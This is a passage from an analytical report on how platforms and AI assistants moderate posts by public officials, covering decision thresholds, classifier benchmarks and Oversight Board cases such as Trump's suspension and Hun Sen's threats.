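Public officials usually get less protection from attacks than other people do. Klonick traces the idea to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the US Supreme Court required officials suing for defamation to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The Court wanted to protect debate on public issues, and it thought officials were well placed to answer their critics. Later cases extended the rule to other public figures, partly because these people had usually chosen public life and its risks.

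Facebook arrived at a similar rule for practical reasons. In 2009 its staff could not tell from a post whether it belonged to a pattern of bullying, so they decided to remove whatever a private person reported as bullying. They excluded public figures so that criticism of presidents and people in the news would stay up. Moderators identified public figures by searching Google News, a method that included people who had never sought attention. Klonick gives the example of "Alex from Target", a shop worker who received death threats after becoming famous in 2014 because a stranger posted a photograph of him at work.

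The reasoning in *Sullivan* fits elected officials much better, because they chose the role and have an audience when they reply. But it justifies only harsh criticism, not death threats, since voters can learn that a minister is incompetent without them. By 2018 Facebook had begun to remove calls for a public figure's death in some circumstances.

In *Platform policy and online abuse*, Cover, Henry and colleagues (2024) examined the terms of service and related policies of 31 platforms to see how openly they set a higher threshold for protecting public figures than for everyone else. They focused on platforms that justified this by appeal to newsworthiness or the public interest. They object that platforms borrowed these ideas from news organisations without the risk assessment, ethics and painstaking work that gave them meaning there. An editor has to decide that readers need an embarrassing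 story about a minister before printing it, but a platform that gives every public figure less protection makes no such decision about any particular insult. The study covers only the content of policies, so it can't show how much abuse platforms leave up.

Weak protection for public figures can also damage the reporting that Gerbrandt and Howard rely on. Facebook's 2018 definition of a public figure included employees of news organisations. CNTI's *Journalists & Online Abuse* reports that most journalists have experienced some form of online harassment, and that some respond by censoring themselves, changing what they cover or leaving the profession. If the journalist who corrected the minister's false information about a polling place gives up after a month of threats, voters may not hear about the minister's next falsehood.

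Someone can accept that officials should have less protection against criticism and still oppose giving them more leeway in what they post, because *Sullivan* protects citizens who criticise the powerful, while an exception for the minister's insult protects a powerful person who is attacking citizens.

### Hosting a statement and answering a question

An AI assistant doesn't publish the minister's post or recommend it to anyone. The user usually has the words already and wants to understand or use them. Brown describes the user as, at most, an "audience of one". This changes how strong each argument is.

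Voters' need to know what their leaders think is a stronger argument when applied to assistants than to platforms. On a platform, the post that tells readers about the insult also spreads the false polling place. When a voter asks an assistant to translate the post, a refusal withholds information from that voter without stopping anyone else from seeing the post. Brown discusses the philosopher Marciel's view that citizens have an interest both in being well informed and in their fellow citizens being well informed. A translation serves the first interest, and adding that the polling stations haven't moved serves both. Marciel's right to information places duties on governments and journalists, so it doesn't follow that a company violates anyone's rights when its assistant refuses, but the right does explain why refusing has a downside.

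The official's own free expression hardly matters when an assistant refuses a request. A minister loses an audience when Facebook removes a post, but loses nothing when Claude declines to translate it for a stranger. The public-record argument is also much weaker, because a private conversation is not an archive. It still supports accurate translation, since an assistant that softens "parasites" to "residents" gives the user a false idea of what the minister said.

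The worry about private referees applies differently to assistants. A platform adds a label that the minister and many readers didn't want, whereas a user who asks ChatGPT whether the stations have moved has asked for a judgement. If ChatGPT declined to answer out of respect for the minister's office, the voter would have only the minister's version. One company answering the same political question for millions of people is still a reason to worry, so the assistant should show its evidence and say when it is weak.

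The argument for equal treatment applies to assistants almost exactly as it does to platforms. If an assistant will translate an ethnic slur by one party's minister, it should translate the same slur by a rival or a private citizen. The demand for rules that people can know in advance also applies, and timing matters even more for assistants. Meta can restore a post after a few days, but a voter who needs a translation before polling day can't use one that arrives afterwards, so developers have to write their exceptions before the user asks.

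Whether the argument from authority applies depends on the task. A translation for one reader is no more dangerous because the speaker is a minister. The minister's rank makes the false claim easier to believe, so an assistant checking the claim should not treat that rank as proof. If the user works for the minister and wants a more persuasive version, the result may reach the whole country under the minister's name, and all of Howard's concerns about powerful speakers apply.

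An assistant needs to distinguish between reporting a statement, endorsing it and helping to spread it. "The minister says the polling stations have moved" reports a claim. If an assistant's summary drops the first three words, it presents the claim as fact. Some philosophers would say that an assistant can't endorse anything. Brown describes an argument by Butlin and Viebahn that only a speaker whom others can sanction can make assertions, and that losing credibility is not bad for a language model in the way it is for a person. Even if they are right, a voter who trusts the shorter sentence will act on it. Developers should therefore judge a summary by what a reasonable reader would take from it.

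When an assistant translates a minister's words, the minister is still the author, and the assistant only has to convey them faithfully. A more persuasive rewrite requires the assistant to choose new words to make people believe the claim. Brown mentions Fisher's argument that people who generate text with a language model don't control it enough to count as its sole authors. If Fisher is right, the developer can't treat the rewrite as purely the user's speech, and so has a reason to refuse the rewrite that doesn't apply to the translation.

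Users can still turn a report into propaganda. A campaign worker can delete the assistant's correction from an accurate translation and post the rest in the eastern districts. The assistant could prevent this only by refusing everyone who wants to read the minister's words in their own language. Once the translation is on a platform, moderators can apply their rule on false polling places to both the translation and the original.

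## The costs of each kind of error and the accuracy of classifiers

An official's position can make a post both more valuable to voters and more dangerous. Before a platform can account for both effects in its software, it has to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be. Wrongful removal means taking down a post that should have stayed up, and wrongful retention means leaving up a post that should have come down. The costs assigned to these errors in the worked examples below are illustrative and have no unit.

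### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that a post breaks a rule, R the cost of wrongful removal and K the cost of wrongful retention. If the platform removes the post, it makes a mistake only if the post broke no rule, so the expected cost is (1 − p)R. If it keeps the post, it makes a mistake only if the post did break a rule, so the expected cost is pK. Removal is cheaper when (1 − p)R is less than pK, which rearranges to:

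p > R / (R + K)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. A platform might think that either mistake is 100 times as costly for a minister's post as for a private person's, because more people see the minister's post and more depends on it. R and K, the costs of the two mistakes, then both rise from 1 to 100, and the threshold stays at 0.5.

The threshold moves only if public office changes one cost more than the other. Suppose the interior minister posts a crude attack on a rival party leader. Voters lose a lot if the platform wrongly removes it (R = 100), and it does limited damage if it wrongly stays up (K = 25), so the threshold rises to 0.8. If the same minister posts a false polling place four days before an election, K might be 400, and with R still at 100 the threshold falls to 0.2. The platform therefore can't tell which way to move the threshold just from knowing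 that a minister wrote the post. A company that raises the threshold for everything officials post is assuming that wrongful removal is always the greater danger.

The rule also requires p to be a true probability, so that about 80 of every 100 posts scored at 0.8 violate the policy. Platforms may set their thresholds with little regard to this reasoning. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that the social network Bluesky labels images automatically when a commercial classifier's score reaches a fixed level, such as 0.96 for self-harm, and describes these thresholds as potentially arbitrary. If the scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.96 would mean that a wrong self-harm label is 24 times as harmful as a missed one, which is hard to believe.

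A moderation error on a minister's post is serious partly because of the size of the post's audience, which a platform can measure for anyone. Halevy and colleagues describe systems that reconsider a post once it has attracted a lot of engagement, partly because a harmful post does more damage as it spreads. These systems can also use the replies as evidence. In their example, 15 comments expressing disbelief within the first 1,000 views make it more likely that a post is a hoax. In the rule, a growing audience raises K and the sceptical comments raise p, whether or not the author holds office.

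### What a human review is worth

Suppose the probability p that a post should be removed is 0.6, and that wrongly removing it and wrongly leaving it up each cost 1. The platform should remove the post, at an expected cost of 0.4, so a reviewer who was always right would save 0.4. For a minister's post with the same p, where each mistake costs 100, that reviewer would save 40. The table shows when a review that costs 0.2 is worth doing.

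| Post | R | K | Remove when p exceeds | A perfect review pays when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private person's post | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Minister's post, both costs higher | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.002 and 0.998 |
| Minister's crude attack on a rival | 100 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.008 and 0.998 |
| Minister's false polling place | 100 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.0005 and 0.998 |

High stakes therefore justify sending nearly every flagged post by a minister to a person, even when they don't justify a different threshold.

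If a reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, human review still lowers the expected cost of the decision on the minister's post at p = 0.6 from 40 to 10. But at p = 0.95, automatic removal has an expected cost of only 5, and a reviewer with the same error rate who ignored the score would raise it to 10.

Platforms can require several reviewers to agree before they remove a post. If two reviewers each made independent mistakes 10% of the time, only 1% of innocent posts would come down, but 19% of violating posts would stay up. With five reviewers in a row, the most that Meta's cross-check programme could involve, 41% of violating posts would stay up. Extra reviewers reduce wrongful removals but leave more violating posts up, so they suit the minister's attack on a rival much better than the false polling place.

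Reviews also take time. Suppose the platform is 90% sure that the post gives a false polling place, and a quarter of the harm will happen before a reviewer decides. Leaving the post up until then has an expected harm of 0.9 × 100 = 90. Removing it at once has an expected harm of at most 0.1 × 100 = 10, and less if the reviewer can quickly restore an accurate post. The platform should hide this post before checking it, but it can leave the attack on the rival up while a reviewer reads it.

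### When a notice is better

A notice, the screen that readers can click through, gives the platform a third choice. Let a be the cost of putting a notice on a post that broke no rule, and b the harm that a violating post still does behind one. The notice has an expected cost of (1 − p)a + pb. Comparing this with the costs of keeping and removing the post shows that a notice is the cheapest choice for some values of p whenever:

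a/R + b/K < 1

The first fraction is how bad a mistaken notice is compared with a mistaken removal. The second is the share of the harm that the notice doesn't prevent.

For the minister's ethnic insult, R and K are both 100. If a mistaken notice does 20 units of harm and an insult behind a notice still does 30, the sum is 0.5, and the notice is the best choice when p is between about 0.22 and 0.73. A notice reduces the harm from the false polling place much less, so b might be 340 out of 400. The sum is then 1.05, and the notice is never the best choice.

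### Exceptions for posts that clearly break a rule

The calculation so far assigns no harm to removing a violating post. Removal is therefore always the better choice when p is 1, which leaves no room for a public-interest exception. To allow for one, the platform has to add a term, V, for what the public loses when it can't see a violating post. The threshold becomes R/(R + K − V). Once V is as large as K, the threshold is 1 or higher, and no score can justify removal.

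A better classifier can't replace an exception, because some posts that deserve one do break a rule. The "Napalm Girl" photograph showed a naked child, so a perfect classifier would have flagged it with complete confidence. More accurate scores would help the newspaper whose screenshot of the minister's post broke no rule, because they would bring p, the estimated probability of a violation, closer to 0. But they would bring p closer to 1 for a post that does break a rule, making removal more likely.

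Suppose everyone agrees that the minister's insult breaks the rule. If V, the public's need for the post, is 60, then removal costs 60, keeping the post costs 100, and a notice costs 30 if readers who want to see the insult click through. For the false polling place, V might be 5, so removal has by far the lowest cost. A violation score can't produce either result, because somebody has to estimate V.

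### Rare violations and false alarms

Violating posts are rare, so even a good classifier's flags are often wrong. Suppose 1% of a million posts break a rule, and a classifier catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of innocent posts. It would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 violating posts and 19,800 of the 990,000 innocent ones, so only about 32% of its flags would be correct.

When this classifier flags a post, p is therefore about 0.32. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the platform should leave the post up unless it has other evidence. If it is checking for false polling places, where the threshold is 0.2, it should remove the post.

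Real violations can be rarer still. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, only about 12% of the flags in the example would be correct. The researchers then tested real classifiers on the tweets and found no threshold that caught most of the hateful ones without also flagging many innocent ones. GPT-5.1, which gave a yes-or-no answer instead of a score, caught much of the hate, but only a very small share of its flags were correct.

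The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so it is practical for people to review the highest-scoring tweets. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system that ranked tweets by their hate score and their engagement in the first ten minutes. Tweets from a minister with a large following would rank near the top without the minister being on any list. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the system would have prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate. For English, preventing 80% would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Costs varied greatly by language, and Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for similar results.

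### Three ways to build in a speaker's office

A developer can give the classifier information about the speaker, set a separate threshold for officials, or send officials' posts to people.

Speaker information is useful when it changes what the words mean. Some slurs are insults when outsiders use them but express solidarity within the group they target. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a classifier for such cases that first models the user's identity and then combines the result with a hate speech model. People also consider who is speaking. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), researchers presented each post once as written by a group member and once as written by an outsider, and modelled which features predicted whether people would report it. Their model used the author's group membership more often than any other feature. But when people considered the text derogatory, they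 tended to treat it the same way whoever had written it.

"Parasites" usually means the same thing whether or not the speaker is a minister, but the speaker's office may still be evidence about p, because some speakers break rules more often than others. If 5% of a minister's posts broke the rule, 71% of the flags in the earlier example would be correct, compared with 32% at the usual rate. However, a classifier trained on past decisions may also reproduce the company's past favouritism. If staff used to excuse ministers' violations, the classifier will rate ministers' insults as less likely to be violations. The score will then include an exception that nobody approved, and outsiders and even the company's own staff will have trouble finding it.

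A separate threshold is easier to see and change, but raising the threshold for officials is a poor way to carry out a public-interest exception because it protects the wrong posts. A minister's ambiguous remark that scores 0.7 stays up, while an unmistakable insult that scores 0.99 still comes down, even though the insult tells voters more about the minister. Thresholds can sensibly differ between rules, because K is much higher for false voting information than for rudeness.

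With escalation, the classifier estimates whether a post breaks a rule, and a person decides whether the public needs to see it anyway. The workload can be manageable. If 20,000 officials each posted five times a day and the classifier flagged about 2.9% of the posts, as in the earlier example, reviewers would have about 2,900 posts to check each day. At ten minutes each, this would take about 60 people working eight-hour days. Those reviewers would have less time for other users' posts, so the platform should escalate posts when the stakes are high, as with a bystander's video of a massacre, and treat public office as only one sign of high stakes.

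### Gaming, impersonation and incumbents

Any advantage for officials' accounts gives people a reason to use them. A minister's supporters could post their most extreme material on the minister's page, where it would face a higher threshold. Halevy and colleagues warn that people who break the rules learn how platforms catch them and adapt, so companies need to keep some of their methods secret. A platform can publish who qualifies for an exception and why without revealing the exact score at which its software acts.

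Platforms must also establish a speaker's status from a verified record of the account, because anyone can begin a post with "As interior minister". Even a verified record fails if someone else takes over the account. A sudden burst of unusual posts from a ministry should therefore make the platform more cautious, whereas an automatic exemption would make it less cautious.

Incumbents can gain an advantage even if nobody cheats. Suppose a platform removes sitting ministers' posts when a classifier scores them above 0.8, and everyone else's when they score above 0.5. If a minister and a challenger attack each other in the same words and both posts score 0.7, the platform removes only the challenger's. Adding candidates to the list of people who get the higher threshold solves part of the problem, but someone who announced a campaign yesterday may not be on it yet. The challenger may also need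 the platform more, since the minister has an official website and can call a press conference.

### How well language models apply written policies

A platform can now give a language model its written policy and ask whether a post breaks it. It can also give the model earlier decisions to follow. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches in September 2026 using ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts they labelled by hand. The set contains 1,000 random posts, 1,000 that Bluesky had moderated, 1,000 similar posts it had left alone, and 1,000 from verified organisations.

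In the instruction-driven tests, the models received Bluesky's labels, sometimes with the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules, or both. In the example-driven tests, they received only the labels and a selection of past decisions. The researchers measured precision (the share of a model's flags that are correct) and recall (the share of violations that it catches), and combined them into an F1 score.

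On random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, with an F1 score of 0.60 from written instructions and 0.59 from typical examples. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Detailed rules helped every model and roughly halved how often the models flagged posts. Processing the examples cost about 2.7 times as much as processing written rules for Gemini and 32 times as much for GPT-5.6, so written rules look like the better choice for most platforms.

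The threshold rule is a reason to read these scores more cautiously. The published rates imply that the random set contained about 24 violating posts. With written instructions, Gemini caught 16 of them, missed 8 and wrongly flagged 13 other posts. Bluesky's system caught 3, missed 21 and wrongly flagged none, so each made 21 mistakes. If missing a violation is four times as bad as a false alarm, Gemini is clearly better, with a weighted error total of 45 against 84 for Bluesky's system. Bluesky's system is better if the weights are reversed, with a total of 21 against 60. With so few violating posts, a few different decisions would also change the result noticeably.

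*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system, built at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, that labels posts by comparing them with precedents. The system reduces a post to its most suspicious phrases, main claim, topic and style, then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case that is similar enough counts as one vote for its label, and if none is similar enough, a person reviews the post. When the policy changes, staff relabel the cases instead of retraining the model. On posts about hostility between men and women, the system beat both prompting and fine-tuning, with precision of up to 86.8% and recall of up to 90.1%.

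This seems to conflict with the Bluesky comparison, where giving models the most similar past posts made them flag far too much, but the methods differ. In the Bluesky tests, a language model read the examples, which included many more violating posts than safe ones. The Xiaohongshu system classifies posts directly by a vote of the cases, and Lu and colleagues set each case's similarity threshold partly to avoid flagging safe posts. Their main test also covered a single topic on their own company's platform, although the system did well on a second benchmark with five categories of content.

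Precedents would create a particular problem in moderating officials' posts. The Xiaohongshu system compares the content of posts and has no field for who wrote them. If staff added the minister's insult to the library as an allowed case, that case would count toward allowing the same insult from anyone.

### Rules with exceptions

To apply a public-interest exception, a model has to recognize when one rule overrides another. The benchmark *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) tests this skill on 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots. For each conversation, a model receives a policy and has to list every rule that the chatbot broke. At the easiest level, the rules are independent. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest level rewrites everything in terms from a fictional regulatory system, so that the model can't rely on prior knowledge.

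GPT-5.5, the best model overall, listed exactly the rules the chatbot had broken in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at the hardest. An exact match is difficult because a typical middle-level policy has about 29 rules, of which the chatbot has broken about six. When a typical answer was allowed to miss one rule and wrongly include another, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 82% of middle-level cases. Its exact-match score at the middle level rose to 51.5% when it judged one rule at a time, so a platform that wants a model to apply an exception should probably ask about the exception separately.

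At the middle level, exceptions caused the most errors for most models. A common error was to apply an exception because a phrase seemed to fit it, even though other context ruled it out. A moderation model with a public-interest exception could make the same mistake by exempting the minister's post, which gives a false polling place, because it is about an election.

Specialised safety models did worse than general ones in both benchmarks. On random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 under its own policy and 0.24 under Bluesky's, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) found less difference between the two types in a test of eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some communities have reclaimed. None of the systems reliably agreed with annotators from those communities. Adding explicit definitions changed the models'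 explanations more than their decisions, so a persuasive explanation that cites the policy is weak evidence that the model followed the policy.

### Political criticism, quotation and satire

Two models given the same policy can disagree about an attack on a politician. In one of the Bluesky examples, a user calls an American politician weak and useless in a string of obscenities. Google's Gemma 4 labelled the post rude because it was full of personal attacks, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe because the policy allows harsh political criticism. But when a post said "Kill it with fire!" about the US government, Gemma accepted it as hyperbole and Qwen labelled it a threat.

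People found such cases difficult too. When Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, two of the researchers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. For these posts, p partly measures how many reasonable reviewers would object, and a better model can't remove that disagreement.

Errors involving quotation are of a different kind, because there is usually a right answer. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers misclassified tweets that quoted or mentioned hate as tweets that expressed it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) gives the example of someone reporting that they had deleted an insulting comment, and found that teaching models the difference between use and mention helps. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) found that language models still had difficulty distinguishing sexist political speech from replies opposing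 it, because the two often share vocabulary and tone.

Newer models also mistake a reported claim for the speaker's own. In one *SafePyramid* conversation, a chatbot said that some people might argue that an AI deserves credit for writing most of a paper, but that most academic guidelines don't allow it to be an author. GPT-5.5 treated this as the chatbot's own suggestion that AI could qualify as a co-author. A model that makes this mistake could treat the newspaper's report, "The minister says the polling stations have moved", as a false claim by the newspaper.

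The evidence on satire is more limited. *SafePyramid* includes scenarios about parody news, and the Bluesky benchmark counts clearly labelled parody as safe, but neither reports a separate score for it.

### Tests that change the speaker

No published test appears to check whether a moderation model's decision changes when the same post comes from a minister rather than a private person. ModerationBench includes posts from verified organisations, some of which are government bodies. With the full written policy, Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 flagged none of the organisations' posts, while four other models flagged about 1.5% to 7%. However, the posts were all harmless, and the researchers had already excluded any that Bluesky had labelled. The posts were also judged without platform metadata, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would respond to an official's position.

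The closest experiment concerns nationality. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. They then repeated the test with the statements attributed to different sources, including "a person", people from China, France and the United States, and other AI models. All four models agreed less when the statements were attributed to a Chinese person. The effect was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, whose agreement fell by about 6% overall and 24% on international politics.

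A speaker's identity can distort a model's judgement. In Germani and Spitale's study, DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. A moderation model might similarly treat a claim about polling stations as correct because an interior minister made it. However, the study measured agreement, and a model can disagree with a post without flagging it for removal. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested moderation decisions, but it varied the political persona of the moderating model rather than the identity of the speaker.

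A small experiment could test this directly. Researchers could attribute the same few hundred posts to a private person, a minister and an opposition candidate, first under a policy that doesn't mention public office. Any difference in the model's decisions would show how it treats officials by default. Researchers could then add an exception for officials and check whether the model also applies it to the example of the false polling place.

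## Documented cases of wrongful removal and of harmful posts left up

Published cases can sometimes show what happens when software, reviewers and senior staff all handle the same post, which error counts from classifier tests can't. Most of the detailed cases come from the Oversight Board, which can ask Meta who looked at a post and what they decided. In the wrongful removals below, people usually made the final decision, often by following their instructions correctly. Software more often contributed by closing reports and appeals before anyone read them.

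### Removals under rules that were too broad

In 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted the "Napalm Girl" photograph on Facebook. Nick Ut's 1972 picture shows nine-year-old Phan Thi Kim Phuc running naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed it under its ban on child nudity, along with copies posted by the newspaper *Aftenposten* and by Norway's Conservative prime minister, Erna Solberg. It reversed its decision that September. Two former employees later told Reuters that trainers had used this photograph to teach moderators what to remove, so the fault was in the rule and not in a classifier or a careless reviewer. An exception for officials would have protected Solberg's copy but left Egeland's offline.

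In March 2019, another politician, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic US senator who was running for president, bought Facebook advertisements calling for the company to be broken up. Facebook took some of them down because they used its logo, then quickly restored them. It is unclear whether software or a person applied this blunt trademark rule.

The Oversight Board's *Colombia protests* decision concerned a 22-second video of people marching against the government, which the page of a regional Colombian news outlet shared in May 2021. One line of their chant used an anti-gay slur against President Iván Duque. A reviewer removed the post under the hate speech rule, and a further human review upheld the removal on appeal. Facebook told the Board that it made no exception for slurs against political leaders.

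The Board agreed that the post broke the slur rule, but ordered Facebook to restore it under the newsworthiness allowance. The protesters had used the slur once, in a chant mainly about the president, at an important moment in Colombian politics. Only the content policy team could grant an allowance. The reviewers had not passed the post to that team, and Facebook had not published its criteria for when they should. The Board identified no software error. Nobody considered an exception until the Board took the case, and Facebook then argued that the post did not deserve one, so the post might have stayed down even if the reviewers had escalated it.

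The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) concerned a post that needed no exception. In July 2022 a member of a Facebook group supporting freedom for Iran posted a cartoon in which the beard of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, formed a fist around a chained woman. The caption included the slogan "marg bar Khamenei". "Marg bar" literally means "death to" but often means "down with". A user reported the post, and a reviewer removed it as a threat. Meta barred the author from creating content for seven days and from taking part in groups for 30. The author appealed, but software closed the appeal without a review.

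Meta restored the post only after the Board selected the case. By then the National Day of Hijab and Chastity, an annual occasion for protests against compulsory headscarves, had passed and both penalties had expired. Meta still maintained that the slogan broke its rule but excused it under a newsworthiness allowance. The Board found that the slogan was political rhetoric and broke no rule.

This difference affected everyone else who used the slogan. Protesters were using it widely, while Meta had granted only 68 newsworthiness allowances worldwide in the year to June 2022. Correcting the rule, unlike granting an allowance for one cartoon, could protect all of those posts. The reviewer had followed Meta's internal guidance, so the first error was in the guidance. The second was in the software, which failed to flag that a person needed to read the appeal.

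The Board also warned against allowing "death to" in every context. The same words would mean something different about Salman Rushdie, whom attackers have tried to kill, or about American politicians during the Capitol riot. A classifier that only recognised the phrase would get some of these cases wrong whether the platform set it to allow or remove the phrase.

### Exceptions that reviewers did not apply

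In the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* case, Facebook removed a post allowed by an exception that it had written but lost. In January 2021, an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan and encouraged people to discuss ending his solitary confinement in Turkey. Öcalan is a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group, and Facebook prohibited support for both. Software flagged the post, and a moderator removed it as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK. Facebook told the user it could not review an appeal because of Covid-19, but a second moderator reviewed the post anyway and also found a violation.

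In 2017, partly because of concern about Öcalan's imprisonment, Facebook wrote guidance that allowed people to discuss the conditions in which prisoners like him were held. It failed to transfer the guidance to a new review system in 2018 and noticed only while preparing its answer to the Board. It restored the post 70 days after removing it. The software and both moderators misjudged the post, but the missing guidance made the mistake much more likely. The Board thought the post should have stayed up even without the guidance, because the user had neither advocated violence nor supported the PKK's ideology.

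Facebook could not determine how many other posts it had removed while the guidance was missing. Those removals could also have trained its classifiers to repeat the mistake, so the Board asked Facebook to exclude them from training data where necessary. Any platform that adds a public-interest exception has a similar problem, because its moderators made their earlier decisions without that exception.

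In the Oversight Board's *Shared Al Jazeera post* case, the exception protected a news organisation but not a user who shared its post. In May 2021 Al Jazeera's Arabic page posted an ultimatum to Israel from the military wing of Hamas. A Facebook user in Egypt shared the post with the comment "Ooh". Another user reported it as terrorism, and an Arabic-speaking moderator removed it. Because of what Facebook called a routing error, the appeal went to a reviewer who spoke no Arabic and had to rely on an automated translation. That reviewer also found a violation. Facebook barred the user from posting for three days and from livestreaming or advertising for 30 days.

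Facebook reversed the decision after the Board selected the case. Two moderators had made the same mistake, and Facebook couldn't explain why because it did not require them to record their reasons. The Board found the mistake understandable because moderators at the time had to treat a quotation from a banned group as support for the group unless the user made another purpose explicit.

Al Jazeera's original post stayed up throughout. Cross-check's extra reviews covered Al Jazeera's page but not the Egyptian user's. The Board held that individuals have as much right to repost news as the media have to publish it. In the example of the interior minister, a platform that protects only the newspaper's account could still remove the correction whenever a reader shares it.

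Moderators can also miss context because they see only part of a post. In January 2025, days before protests against Argentina's president, Javier Milei, an Instagram user posted a political poem spread over several images. Moderators assessed only one image, which contained slurs, and Meta wrongly removed part of the poem. The Oversight Board recommended showing reviewers the whole post before they decide.

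When a person wrongly bans an image, software can remove every copy of it. In September 2020 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating someone. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of prohibited images, so software removed the post. The Oversight Board warned that these banks can amplify the effect of one bad decision.

### Donald Trump's suspension

On 6 January 2021, as rioters occupied the US Capitol, President Donald Trump posted a one-minute video on Facebook and Instagram. He told the rioters to go home in peace, but repeated the false claim that the election had been stolen and said, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed the video after 80 minutes. That evening Trump posted a written statement that referred to "great patriots" and told people to "remember this day forever". Facebook removed it within eight minutes and blocked him from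 posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely. Facebook acted under its rule against praising people engaged in violence. The Oversight Board's case description does not specify whether software or people found the posts.

In *Former President Trump's suspension*, the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's decisions to remove Trump's posts and suspend his accounts. It rejected the indefinite penalty because Facebook's rules did not provide for one, and gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty. Clegg (2021), in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook’s Decision to Suspend Donald Trump’s Accounts*, maintained that the suspension had been "necessary and right". Facebook later set the suspension at two years and restored the accounts in early 2023.

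A classifier that detected only calls to violence could easily have missed Trump's video, in which he repeatedly calls for peace. The video broke the rules because he praised people while they were rioting. His position also made his words more dangerous, since some rioters said they had come because the president asked them to.

The history of Trump's accounts is better evidence of special treatment than the two posts. Facebook had previously removed five posts from Trump's page and recorded one strike, for an August 2020 post that broke its rule on Covid-19 misinformation, but it had not restricted the account. It told the Board that it had never given Trump a newsworthiness allowance, but reviewers or software had initially marked 20 other items as violations before Facebook decided they broke no rule. If the initial findings were wrong, the further review prevented 20 wrongful removals,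 but if some were right, Trump received exceptions that Facebook did not record as such. The number alone doesn't show which happened, and the Board asked Facebook to compare the error rates of cross-check and ordinary enforcement.

The Board wanted the same rules for everyone but thought a speaker's influence should count when Facebook assesses the risk of harm. It noted that heads of state can have greater power to cause harm than other people. It also doubted that a firm line between political leaders and other influential users was always useful, because anyone with a large audience can contribute to serious harm. It said newsworthiness should not take priority when a platform must act urgently to prevent such harm.

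### Hun Sen's threats

Facebook acted on Trump's posts within hours, but Hun Sen's speech threatening the Cambodian opposition stayed up for more than five months after he streamed it on 9 January 2023. Three users filed five reports about the video, which lasted an hour and 41 minutes. Meta's software gave the reports low priority and closed them without human review. After the users appealed, two reviewers found no violation. Meta's policy and subject experts recognised the threats on 18 January but granted a newsworthiness allowance.

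Meta argued that the threats were not specific, had no link to an armed conflict, and took up only a few minutes of a speech mostly about politics and government. It also thought that Cambodians needed to know about possible violence by their government, particularly because local media had not reported the threats. The Oversight Board rejected much of this reasoning. Hun Sen had named at least one opponent. One of the two outlets Meta cited as having reported the threats had been based in Cambodia until the government shut it down. The Board also thought most Cambodians already knew that members of the regime made such threats, so the video was less valuable as a warning than Meta supposed.

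According to the Board, software failed to send the reports for human review, the reviewers failed to recognise a threat, and the experts recognised it but gave too much weight to its news value. Better software could have fixed the first error, and might have helped with the second by finding the relevant minutes in a long video. The third was a disagreement between the experts and the Board about what the public gains from seeing a ruler threaten people.

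Meta's *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister* (August 2023) explained why the company would remove the video but reject the Board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months. After the Trump ruling, Meta had created a protocol for suspending public figures during temporary crises. It compared unrest, media restrictions and losses of human rights with Cambodia's usual conditions and decided that the country did not qualify. It also feared that if long-term repression were enough to justify a suspension, the suspension might never end and people would lose a source of information about their leader.

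The Board had proposed a fixed suspension with a reassessment before it ended, which would have addressed the reasonable worry about endless suspensions. Measuring a crisis against a country's usual conditions also perversely favors leaders who have threatened opponents for decades. They may keep their accounts because the latest threat is nothing unusual, while a leader who suddenly turns to violence may lose one. The International Commission of Jurists' *Optics and Opacity* found Meta's explanation confusing and stressed the risk of further abuses. Cambodia's government allowed Facebook to keep operating but banned the Board's members from visiting, according to Radio Free Asia's *Meta rejects its oversight board’s advice to suspend Hun Sen’s Facebook account*.

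Meta also said in its response that it had enrolled the vast majority of heads of state and senior government members in cross-check, but it acknowledged that the programme was mainly meant to prevent wrongful removals, not to find harmful posts. It was considering giving its classifiers extra signals, including whether a post came from a head of state, so that possible incitement would reach reviewers sooner. This seems a good use of information about a speaker's office.

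### The Brazilian general

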